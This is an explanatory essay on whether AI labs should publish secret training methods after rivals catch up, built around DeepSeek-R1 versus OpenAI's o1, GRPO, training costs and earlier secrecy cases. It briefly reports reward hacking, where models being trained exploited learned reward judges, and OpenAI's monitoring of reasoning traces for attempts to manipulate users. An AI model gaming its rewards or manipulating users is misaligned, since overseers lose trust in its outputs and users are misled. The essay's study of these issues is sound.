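# Publishing withheld AI training methods after competitors catch up

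## What is withheld, and why would a rival's success change the case for secrecy?

Companies that develop large AI models usually withhold some of what they know about training them, so that competitors take longer to catch up. Suppose one company finds a way to train a language model that solves mathematics problems far better than earlier models. It sells access to the model but says little about the method. Eight months later, a competitor's model scores about as well on the same tests. A researcher at the first company then proposes publishing the method, because outside scientists would learn something and the competitor evidently no longer needs the help. OpenAI was in roughly this position in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests.

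The question may come up again with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has begun to use recurrent depth, an architecture that passes information through the same layers several times before producing the next word. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said the company will share more details of Astra's architecture.

### What a developer can release

The method behind R1, and as far as outsiders can tell behind o1, is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Training starts from a model that already predicts text well. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as an equation to solve or a function to write that must pass certain tests. Each attempt includes a reasoning trace, the text the model writes while working towards an answer. The training software then adjusts the model so that text like that in the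 attempts with the right answer becomes more likely, and text like that in the others less likely. Over many problems, this tends to produce longer traces, in which the model tries an approach, checks it and sometimes drops it.

A team needs much more than that one-paragraph outline to make the method work. It has to choose the problems and their difficulty, keep the model from earning rewards for wrong answers that the checker accepts, and avoid plausible variations that waste a month of computing. All of this takes training insight, which is knowledge that others lack about how to build or train a model, including the knowledge that an approach fails. A recipe is a set of training insights complete enough for a competent team to follow, and it is what the researcher in the example wants to publish.

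A developer can release other things without releasing its training method. It can release the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter the model, though the weights do not show how the developer arrived at them. It can let users see the model's reasoning traces, which other developers may collect for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Or it can provide only an existence proof, by revealing that the model works. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) observed in *Information Hazards* that merely demonstrating something like a nuclear bomb can make another party more likely to try to build one and succeed. A company that sells access to a new kind of model provides an existence proof at launch, even if it withholds everything else.

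Publishing a scientific insight, code or model weights helps different groups. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that a strong insight matters most to highly capable groups that could not quite have found it themselves. Code is more useful to less capable groups, since the capable ones could reconstruct it from the paper. Weights are most useful to those who cannot afford to train the model at all. Publishing the method and releasing the model are therefore separate proposals, and each needs its own justification.

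The rival's side needs the same care. Parity is the point at which another developer shows the same capability, and it can leave the rest of the world knowing very different amounts:

- In closed parity, the rival publishes nothing. Two companies can now do the thing, and everybody else has a second existence proof.
- In open-weight parity, the rival releases its model. Outsiders can run it, study it and distil from it, but they still have to guess at much of the training.
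- In open-recipe parity, the rival publishes its method, and a competent team anywhere can try to follow it.

Open-weight models now tend to catch up with closed ones quickly, within only a few months according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models. The recurrent-depth case fits the scheme less neatly, because the method was partly public before the capability appeared. In explaining the technique, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka compared the claims about Astra with the design of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that already reused its layers. A model of that size does not match Astra, so an idea can be public even when only one developer has shown what it does at full scale.

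### Lead time, and two kinds of harm

Publication dates are a poor measure of lead time, which is how long a developer has a capability before others do. The essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that roughly three to nine months pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when it is publicly announced. If that is roughly right, two models released half a year apart may have reached the capability in the same month, or a year apart. A lead also outlasts publication to some extent. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), noted that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may briefly have an effective monopoly even after explaining it to everyone.

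Leaks also shorten leads. When the AI safety company Conjecture drew up rules for its staff, it calculated that if each person has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that thirty people all keep them is 21 per cent.

A lead has obvious commercial value. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold certain papers back for six months, a change that *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) attributes to the wish to stay ahead of competitors. There is also a safety reason for wanting a lead. Bostrom imagined a developer whose very advanced system is finished except for a control mechanism that needs six more months of work. The developer can stop to do that work if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a few weeks ahead, stopping lets a competitor who may be less careful take the lead. In Bostrom's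 account, faster progress across the whole field also leaves everyone less time to prepare.

The vocabulary for these harms comes largely from Bostrom's earlier paper, which defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An acceleration hazard is harm from making AI capabilities arrive sooner, for rivals or for the field. Bostrom's typology doesn't use that term, but the idea combines two hazards it does include. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a competitor learns something that weakens one's own position. A development hazard is the risk that progress in a field produces capabilities with bad consequences, independently of any existing competition. Conjecture was concerned with development hazards. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* restricts information because it might bring forward artificial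 general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI as able as people across the board, whether or not the recipient competes with Conjecture.

A misuse hazard is the risk of giving someone the means to do deliberate harm. Bostrom's closest term is "enemy hazard", the risk that an adversary becomes stronger by learning something, but he classes technology that many kinds of people could abuse as a "development hazard".

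Publishing a training method creates an acceleration hazard if it helps others reach a capability sooner. Suppose a rival would have reached a capability in June with the help of a paper published in March, but instead reached it in November without help. Publishing in March would have brought that date forward by five months. Publishing in December can't bring it forward at all, so the hazard seems to have ended along with the lead, especially the competitive part of it. The hazard from speeding up the wider field depends on how many other developers are still working towards the same capability, and on what any of them would build next.

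The risk of misuse depends on who has the means, and one more holder can matter even when many already exist. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether anyone should have published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Several states already had nuclear weapons by then, but they argue that publication would still have increased the capacity of India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities. Centrifuge blueprints would not have helped anyone build better bunkers. They make the same point about AI, arguing that one should consider all potential wrongdoers and not just the most capable, who might have found the knowledge anyway.

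A training recipe is less tied to a particular use than a centrifuge design. Bostrom observed in the paper on openness that basic AI research is seldom specific to an application and instead yields general techniques. Someone who wanted to do harm with a recipe for reasoning would first need money, computing power and skilled labour to turn it into a model. An open-weight model of similar ability may offer a shorter route to harm, but publishing the recipe could still be hazardous.

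### The parity argument

The researcher's proposal at the start can now be set out in steps.

1. The only harm that publication could do was to cost the developer its lead time.
2. The rival's success has ended that lead.
3. Publication would therefore change nothing for the worse.
4. Any benefit, however small, is therefore enough to justify it.

Step 3 is a claim about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if the developer publishes and what would have happened otherwise. It follows from the first two steps only if "lead" means the same thing in both. In step 1 it means a lead over everyone whose progress could matter, but in step 2 it appears to mean a lead over one rival.

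Similar arguments are several years old. When OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that a malicious group could do the same and that holding the model back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss the more general argument that publication does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. They accept that a paper has less effect if an attacker might get the knowledge anyway, but they think researchers should not use another group's expected publication to justify their own. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". A company deciding whether to publish one ageing method would then have to consider a rule under which every leader's methods come out soon after the first rival catches up. This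 objection is weaker if the rival has already published the method, because the company no longer has to predict what others will do.

Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, collected a similar idea under the name "counterfactual rarity", meaning how many others already have a piece of information or will soon have it regardless. When rarity is low, the advice is to worry less about the information itself and think about controlling what people do with it. Another view in the collection is that discussing public knowledge is no hazard at all. Florian Dorner objected in a comment that public knowledge comes in types and degrees, and that a blanket rule would make it too easy to rationalise disclosure.

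Step 1 would fail if publication created a risk of misuse, or if a closer race were dangerous in itself and not just unwelcome to the company that had been ahead. The effect of disclosure on competition among the leading developers is therefore directly relevant. So is the developers' record of publishing after rivals have caught up, since they should be willing to publish then if they are protecting only their lead time. A six-month embargo at least resembles the behaviour of an organisation that expects a secret to lose its value.

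Step 2 depends on whether equal performance means equal knowledge. A rival might reach the same score by a different method, or by distillation, and still lack much of what the first developer knows. DeepSeek-R1 is a good case to examine because DeepSeek released far more than a score. Comparing what it made public with what OpenAI had withheld shows how much of a lead one rival's success can eliminate.

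Step 3 requires a separate calculation for each actor. A group that would have needed eight months to find a method, but needs only three to turn a published recipe into a working model, gains five months, while a group that already has the method gains nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe expect the largest gains in a "Goldilocks zone" of actors who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it. Weaker actors, those well behind the leaders in computing power, staff or money, may fall inside that zone or below it, depending on what the recipe requires.

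Revealing that a laboratory uses a training method may carry risk even when the method is already published. Bostrom used the term attention hazard for the risk of drawing notice to a potent idea that is already "known". Conjecture, for example, presumes it hazardous to let outsiders learn that it has used a published technique to train networks faster. The literature contains many techniques that might work, and other developers can learn from a leading laboratory's confirmation which ones deserve a large training run. Whether the counterfactual impact of publishing at parity is zero or just small depends on whether that confirmation saves them days or months.

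If it is small, step 4 needs an actual benefit to weigh against it, and the benefit most often offered is help to safety research. Secret information is much easier to disclose than disclosed information is to make secret again, as a comment in Nonlinear's collection points out, so it matters all the more how much a late recipe would help that research and whether a narrower disclosure would help as much. A developer that is unsure of step 3 can still publish next year.

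## What did DeepSeek-R1 make public that OpenAI had kept back?

When DeepSeek released R1, just over four months after OpenAI announced o1, it published both the model's weights and a paper on how it had trained them. R1 therefore brought open-weight and open-recipe parity on the same day. The main dates are these:

- **February 2024.** DeepSeek publishes *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduces Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm it later uses for R1.
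- **12 September 2024.** OpenAI announces o1 and releases an early version, o1-preview.
- **20 November 2024.** DeepSeek lets the public try R1-Lite-Preview, a first reasoning model whose traces users can read.
- **20 January 2025.** DeepSeek releases R1 with its weights and a preprint.
- **17 September 2025.** *Nature* publishes a peer-reviewed version of the paper, with more detail about data, safety and cost.

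DeepSeek had therefore published its algorithm, GRPO, seven months before o1 appeared. But *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a small model, with 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate worked solutions. Nobody outside the leading laboratories had yet shown that reinforcement learning on a much larger model, without imitation training first, would produce long reasoning traces and much higher scores.

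### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, mostly reports results. One of its main tests was the AIME, a 15-problem exam that helps select the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Given a single attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74.4 per cent of the 2024 problems and OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9.3 per cent.

The announcement contains much less about method. OpenAI wrote that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught the model to use its "chain of thought", OpenAI's name for the reasoning trace, productively, and that the training needed relatively little data. Two plots showed accuracy on the AIME rising, one with the computing power used for reinforcement learning and the other with the computing power used for each answer. OpenAI also described what the model had learned to do, such as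 correcting its mistakes and switching to another approach when one failed, and published full traces for several difficult problems.

OpenAI left out nearly everything a team would need to repeat the work. It did not name the algorithm, say whether it rewarded only the final answer or also the intermediate steps, or describe the training problems. Apart from the published examples, users saw only a model-written summary of each reasoning trace.

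In its announcement, OpenAI explained why it hid the traces, but not why it withheld the algorithm, the rewards and the data. It wanted to monitor the traces for signs of, for example, an attempt to manipulate the user. It argued that this would work only if it did not train the model to keep its traces polite or compliant, and it did not want to show users traces without that training. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". A rival's success weakens the competitive reason but not the monitoring reason.

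*o1 a technical primer* cites the computer scientist Sasha Rush, who pointed out that readers could still work out quite a lot from the wording of the announcement. The primer concluded that reinforcement learning had made o1 better at searching for solutions within its own trace, without a separate search program. It called this the simplest way to add search to a language model. But it conceded that nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how o1 worked, so a team that wanted to copy it still had several plausible designs to choose from.

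### R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained two models, and the simpler one, R1-Zero, demonstrated the idea more clearly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a text-predicting model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Developers usually train such a model on human-written solutions before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. Using a short template, DeepSeek asked the model to give its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own tags, without constraining what the reasoning contained.

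The reward combined two rule-based scores, which DeepSeek weighted equally. The accuracy reward was 1 if the attempt passed the program's check and 0 otherwise. The format reward encouraged the model to keep its reasoning between the tags.

DeepSeek chose not to use a neural reward model, a second network trained to rate answers. It had found that in long training runs, the model being trained learns to produce answers that get high ratings but are not good, a problem known as reward hacking. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* makes a related point about earlier uses of reinforcement learning in chatbots, where the reward depended on people's subjective preferences about what they read. A program can check the answer to a sum without relying on such preferences.

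DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps. In each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. An attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long until step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit. The model's scores and the length of its attempts then jumped. Over the run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent when the model answered each problem several times and the researchers took the most common answer.

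Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" also became five to seven times as frequent in the model's reasoning traces during training, although no one had shown it examples of self-correction at this stage. DeepSeek acknowledged that the base model's web data already contained a great deal of mathematical reasoning, so the model could produce plausible solutions from the start and reinforcement learning could select the good ones. The company's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters had not meaningfully improved results on the AIME, and it advised others to start with a large, capable base model.

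### How GRPO scores an attempt

GRPO judges each attempt against the other attempts at the same question. Call the mean reward over all $G$ attempts $m$, and the standard deviation of those rewards $s$. Attempt $i$, which earns the reward $r_i$, then has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring the format reward. Each right attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. If 12 of the 16 are right, each right attempt has about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. A success on the harder problem therefore has three times the weight in training of a success on the easier one.

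If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a later variant of the algorithm, DAPO, that filters out such questions.

The advantages enter the quantity that training tries to increase:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

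Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Making a good attempt more likely raises $\rho_i$ and therefore $J$. The clip function stops this increase in $J$ once $\rho_i$ passes $1+\varepsilon$, so that a few lucky attempts can't change the model too much in one update. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes differences between the model and a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, which allowed the model to change substantially over the whole run.

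A training recipe includes settings that a formula leaves open, such as the value of $\varepsilon$. Practitioners commonly use a value around 0.2. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek used 10, so the limit took effect for a good attempt only when it had become eleven times as likely. The company reported that a lower value discarded the training signal from many tokens and made the model worse, while a higher one could make training unstable. A team that had read only *DeepSeekMath* would have had to find this out by trial and error.

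GRPO may have been less essential. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computing power. When DeepSeek compared the two on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close after careful tuning. OpenAI could well have trained o1 with a different algorithm.

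*Reasoning Curriculum* attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. That is a passing remark and nobody has measured the effect, but GRPO had been public for almost a year before R1 appeared. If R1's success did more to popularize GRPO than its first publication did, then a well-known developer's confirmation that a method works at scale can matter more than the method's availability. GRPO is still in use. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) computes the advantage with the same formula, though it drops the penalty for drifting.

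### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages.

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek collected several R1-Zero traces for each of thousands of problems and kept the ones that were readable and led to a correct answer. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same manner, and people checked the results. The company then trained the base model to imitate these examples.
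2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This stage used GRPO and the rule-based rewards again. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language, and accepted a slight loss of performance in return for readable text.
3. **Rejection sampling and fine-tuning.** The model from the second stage answered a large set of problems several times, and DeepSeek kept only correct answers, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, and trained on the whole collection.
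4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** Rules still judged the reasoning problems, while neural reward models judged helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these learned judges only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them if training went on for longer.

DeepSeek tested the model after every stage. The table gives its scores on the 2024 AIME and on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model follows general instructions, in which another language model chooses the better of two answers.

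| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability. After the cold start, the model scored almost 19 points lower than R1-Zero on the AIME. The next two stages recovered those points, and after all four stages R1 scored less than 2 points higher than R1-Zero. The four-stage process mostly made the model more useful to ordinary users. A competitor that already knew how to turn a raw model into a pleasant assistant would therefore have gained most from the short recipe for R1-Zero.

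*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, explains that DeepSeek developed reasoning skills with strict rules before it introduced judges that a model can fool, because those skills are fragile at first. The survey, though written by specialists, misreads the published recipe on a point that would change the training run. It describes the third stage as continuing from the model that the second stage produced, whereas DeepSeek wrote that it went back to the base model and trained that on the new examples.

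### Scores and cost

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024. On the 2024 AIME, R1 scored 79.8 per cent and o1 79.2, a difference of about a tenth of a problem on a 15-problem exam. R1 was also slightly ahead on two other tests of mathematics and programming. But o1 led by 4 points on graduate-level science questions and by 17 on short factual questions. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because the model was difficult to access from mainland China.

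The 2024 exam problems were online before DeepSeek finished collecting its training data, and the company conceded that its filters could miss paraphrased copies. The 2025 exam is a cleaner test because it took place after R1's release. R1 solved 75 per cent of the problems on that exam, and o1 solved 80 per cent. It is fair to describe R1 as about as good as o1 at mathematics, allowing for a gap of several points.

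The cost of R1 became public only with the *Nature* version. DeepSeek put it at 294,000 US dollars, assuming that an hour on one Nvidia H800 chip rents for 2 dollars:

| Part of the work | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Training R1-Zero took a little over eight days on 512 chips, and training R1 took another three and a half days on the same chips. These figures exclude the base model, a text predictor on which DeepSeek had spent about 6 million dollars more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Turning the base model into a reasoning model cost about a twentieth as much as building the base model.

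The total also omits the preparatory runs with a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek mentioned separately and did on a different type of chip. It leaves out salaries, the small models that failed to improve, and the methods that the team tried and abandoned. Repeating the successful runs would therefore cost roughly 294,000 dollars for a developer that already had the base model, the software and the right settings. Finding the method cost more, but DeepSeek has not said how much more. The lower figure is the relevant one for developers who have the paper, so publishing the method could save them money.

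### What became public, and what stayed secret

| | OpenAI on o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek on R1, January and September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General approach | Reinforcement learning on reasoning traces | The same, with and without prior fine-tuning |
| Algorithm | Not named | GRPO, with formula and settings |
| Rewards | Not described | Rules for accuracy, format and language; learned judges for general tasks |
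| Training problems | Not described | Types and numbers described; the data itself withheld |
| Reasoning traces | A few examples, otherwise summaries | Visible in full |
| Weights | Withheld | Released, along with six smaller models trained on R1's outputs |
| Cost | Not given | Given for the final runs |

DeepSeek did not release its training data, which was its biggest omission. Anyone following the published method would have to assemble tens of thousands of problems with reliable answers and, for the programming problems, tests good enough to catch wrong solutions.

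DeepSeek published its own method, which reaches roughly o1's level, and OpenAI's method might differ from it in any row of the table. The best public evidence that the two overlap came from Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's senior research executives. On 28 January 2025 he congratulated DeepSeek on X and wrote that the R1 paper showed DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had found on its way to o1.

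Chen did not say which ideas, and by writing "some" he left open the possibility that DeepSeek had missed others. But eight days after R1's release, he had confirmed in one sentence that OpenAI and DeepSeek had converged on at least part of the same approach. Until then, readers of the R1 paper could suspect that o1 worked quite differently and perhaps better. OpenAI said somewhat more about its reasoning models later in 2025.

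### Did DeepSeek train R1 on OpenAI's outputs?

Chen's word "independently" is in some tension with press reports from the same month (January 2025), which suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train R1. If DeepSeek did use this technique, called distillation, R1's scores would be much weaker evidence of what the company could do on its own.

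During peer review for *Nature*, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. The company admitted that the base model had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which it may have picked up some of their knowledge. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately included synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of the base model's training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the same account, so both reports rely on the company's own statements.

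Some circumstantial evidence supports DeepSeek. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, which a rival would most have wanted to copy, and showed only final answers and summaries. DeepSeek's web data ended in July 2024, two months before o1 came out, so any OpenAI text in it must have come from older models that reasoned far less well.

The company also ran a control experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, too early to have been trained on o1's output. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, the model solved 22.3 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems. The standard version, which Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions, solved 7.9 per cent. On the 2025 exam, the scores were 18.1 and 4.6 per cent. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce such a gain without o1's output, although a result from a 7-billion-parameter model can't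 prove what R1, which is almost a hundred times as large, was trained on.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 had never trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought other laboratories' replication attempts showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them.

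Even if the recipe works without OpenAI's data, as Tunstall argues, DeepSeek could still have used some of that data the first time. DeepSeek's denial, as reported, covers only reasoning examples. It does not cover the origin of the writing and factual answers that the company reused from part of an older collection for R1's third stage. This uncertainty makes it harder to judge how much DeepSeek had worked out alone by January 2025, but it matters much less to a third developer, who only needs to know whether the published recipe works.

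### Did the o1 announcement give the idea away?

In June 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts as roon started an argument over whether the few sentences OpenAI did publish in its o1 announcement had given rivals the idea. Critics replied that the parts of that idea were already public. Some thought silence would have delayed rivals by perhaps a month, and the highest estimates were one to two years. These are all opinions, and the wide range suggests that nobody had much data.

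Laboratories choosing between research programmes learned from OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1 that reinforcement learning on reasoning traces worked, and that it kept working as OpenAI spent more on it. The releases that followed look like responses. DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview ten weeks after the announcement. R1 came out on the same day as Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, which published a detailed technical report but no weights. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, a set of teaching slides, calls R1 "a surprisingly fast o1 replication".

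The same dates can support the critics. Ten weeks is very little time to start from nothing, so DeepSeek had probably done much of the work already, and *DeepSeekMath* shows that it had at least the algorithm. Two companies building on the same public research might also have finished at about the same time without any prompting. There were also hints before the announcement. Journalists had been writing for months about a secret OpenAI reasoning project, first called Q* and then Strawberry, and Interconnects' *reverse engineering openai o1* remarked that observers had expected the release well in advance.

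The critics' estimates may also differ because "silence" can mean two things. OpenAI could have sold o1 without saying anything about its training. Rivals would still have had the scores, the press reports and a product that visibly paused before answering, so a month's delay seems plausible. Or OpenAI could have kept the model to itself, leaving rivals with no proof that such a model could be built. A delay of a year or more is easier to believe in that case, but OpenAI would have had to give up the revenue from o1 in the meantime.

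If a few sentences really saved competitors a year, then information that looks trivial can be very valuable to a capable team, and a developer should be careful even with small confirmations. But those competitors would also have received most of the benefit in September 2024, so publishing the full recipe later would help them less.

Dated records from inside the rival laboratories would settle most of this. If DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning to lengthen reasoning traces before 12 September 2024, the announcement can't have given the company the idea, though it could have encouraged it to spend more. If the first such run began a week after the announcement, roon's suspicion would be much more plausible.

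In the R1 paper, DeepSeek wrote that it "conducted experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B (released August 2024) prior to the launch" of o1. Read literally, this means the experiments came before the launch. However, their stated purpose was to use a base model that had never seen reasoning traces like o1's, and for that only the model's release date matters. The reported results include the 2025 AIME, so DeepSeek did at least some of the testing in 2025. DeepSeek could publish the start dates from its training logs without revealing anything else about its methods.

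Another test is how other developers responded to the announcement. Some already had reinforcement learning programmes in September 2024 and others had none. If both groups moved computing power and staff to reasoning models within weeks, the announcement probably changed their plans. If those with programmes carried on much as before and finished first, the critics' lower estimate would be closer to the truth.

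## Have developers published once rivals caught up?

Organisations that kept a method secret have sometimes disclosed it after others caught up, but rarely quickly or in full. DeepSeek's R1 paper is not an example, because DeepSeek had not been withholding the method for long. OpenAI had withheld its method, and had to decide whether to disclose it now that a competitor had published a version. Much of the detailed writing on how to train reasoning models comes from newcomers like DeepSeek, and counting their papers as late disclosures would make the developers that first withheld the methods look far more open than they have been.

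### Three older secrets

In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Over the next four years his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical ways to do it. Outsiders then rediscovered the idea, now called public-key cryptography. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published it in 1976, and a year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the RSA cipher, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until December 1997.

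Ellis had explained the agency's thinking in a history he wrote in 1987, which GCHQ released with the announcement. He wrote that most scientists gain by publishing first, but that cryptography is worth most when adversaries know least about it. Agencies therefore normally reveal such secrets only for historical accuracy, once secrecy clearly has no further benefit. This resembles the parity argument, except that the agency keeps the secret until someone shows that secrecy no longer helps. GCHQ accepted this only after two decades of open research on the subject.

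In the early 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. By 1974 the designers knew of differential cryptanalysis, an attack that encrypts pairs of messages with chosen differences and works out the key from the differences between the results. They strengthened the cipher against it but did not publish their reasons. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990. About four years later, in 1994, Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, disclosed in IBM's research journal that his team had already known about it. According to Coppersmith, IBM had consulted the US National Security Agency and concluded that explaining the design would reveal an attack that worked on many ciphers, and would weaken the country's advantage in cryptography. IBM's secrecy thus protected a lead and limited misuse, and Biham and Shamir's paper had removed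 most of both reasons for it.

OpenAI's only stated reason for holding back the full GPT-2 in February 2019 was that people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in stages, and released the largest in November, about eleven weeks after the two Brown students published their copy. The copy may have had little to do with this, because OpenAI was already following a staged plan and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It released only the weights, and never published the collection of web pages it had trained the model on.

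In all three cases, outsiders had made the idea or a working copy public before the original holder published. None of these organisations published because a single rival had privately matched it, so the cases provide little evidence about what developers do when a rival catches up without publishing.

### What OpenAI disclosed after R1

With R1, a rival had caught up with OpenAI, as had happened before disclosure in the older cases. OpenAI's first response was conciliatory. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered a question on Reddit about releasing weights and publishing more research. He wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that some of his colleagues disagreed and this was not the company's highest priority.

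In the same session Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, promised that users would soon see more of the models' reasoning, but not necessarily all of it, because full traces would lead to "competitive distillation". That reason still applied after R1's release, because a competitor with a good reasoning model can still learn from the traces of a better one, and OpenAI released a newer model, o3-mini, on the day Weil wrote. A week later OpenAI gave o3-mini's users fuller summaries, but a model still rewrote the traces to remove unsafe content and simplify complicated ideas.

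OpenAI's most informative technical disclosure of that period was a February 2025 paper, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. It described a version of o1 that the company had prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. For each part of a problem, the model generated 10,000 candidate programs, and a hand-built procedure grouped and ranked them to choose up to 50 submissions. The system finished around the middle of the field. A later model, o3, scored above the gold-medal threshold on the same problems under the same submission limit, without the hand-built procedure. o3 had learned to write a slow but simple program and use it to check a faster one.

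That result gave competitors evidence that more reinforcement learning would make ranking procedures unnecessary, which could save a team months of work on them. But OpenAI did not describe the reinforcement learning itself in enough detail for another team to follow.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. The model card gave the architecture, including the number of layers and the larger model's 117 billion parameters, and reported that training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours. Users could read the full reasoning traces. OpenAI wrote that the reasoning training used techniques similar to those behind o3, but it left out the algorithm, the rewards and the problems used in training.

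Within seven months of R1, OpenAI had released the weights and traces of models weaker than its best. It had still not disclosed the parts of the method that its o1 announcement left out and DeepSeek had published in full. In the training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company wrote only that its models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes, which is roughly what it had said about o1 two years earlier.

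One explanation is that a training method can stay in use after the model it produced is retired. OpenAI retired o1 but presumably kept improving the method and used it for each later model. A full account of the 2024 version might reveal a good deal about the current one. If so, the secret would still have had commercial value after a rival matched o1.

### Other developers since 2025

Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considers strategic applies whether or not a competitor catches up in the meantime. Former researchers also told the Financial Times that the company was reluctant to release work that made its own Gemini models look bad, and it would still have that motive after competitors caught up.

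Such an embargo also makes late publication hard to count, because outsiders can't tell a paper that DeepMind has held for six months from a new one. Some developers may therefore disclose more methods after rivals catch up than the public record suggests, although the public can't check their schedules.

Newcomers continued to publish at launch. In June 2026 Microsoft, which had relied heavily on OpenAI's models for its products, released a detailed report on its own reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. Like DeepSeek, Microsoft had no established lead in reasoning models to give up, and a detailed report helps a newcomer win customers and recruits. A shortage of money or computing power can't explain its openness, because Microsoft has plenty of both.

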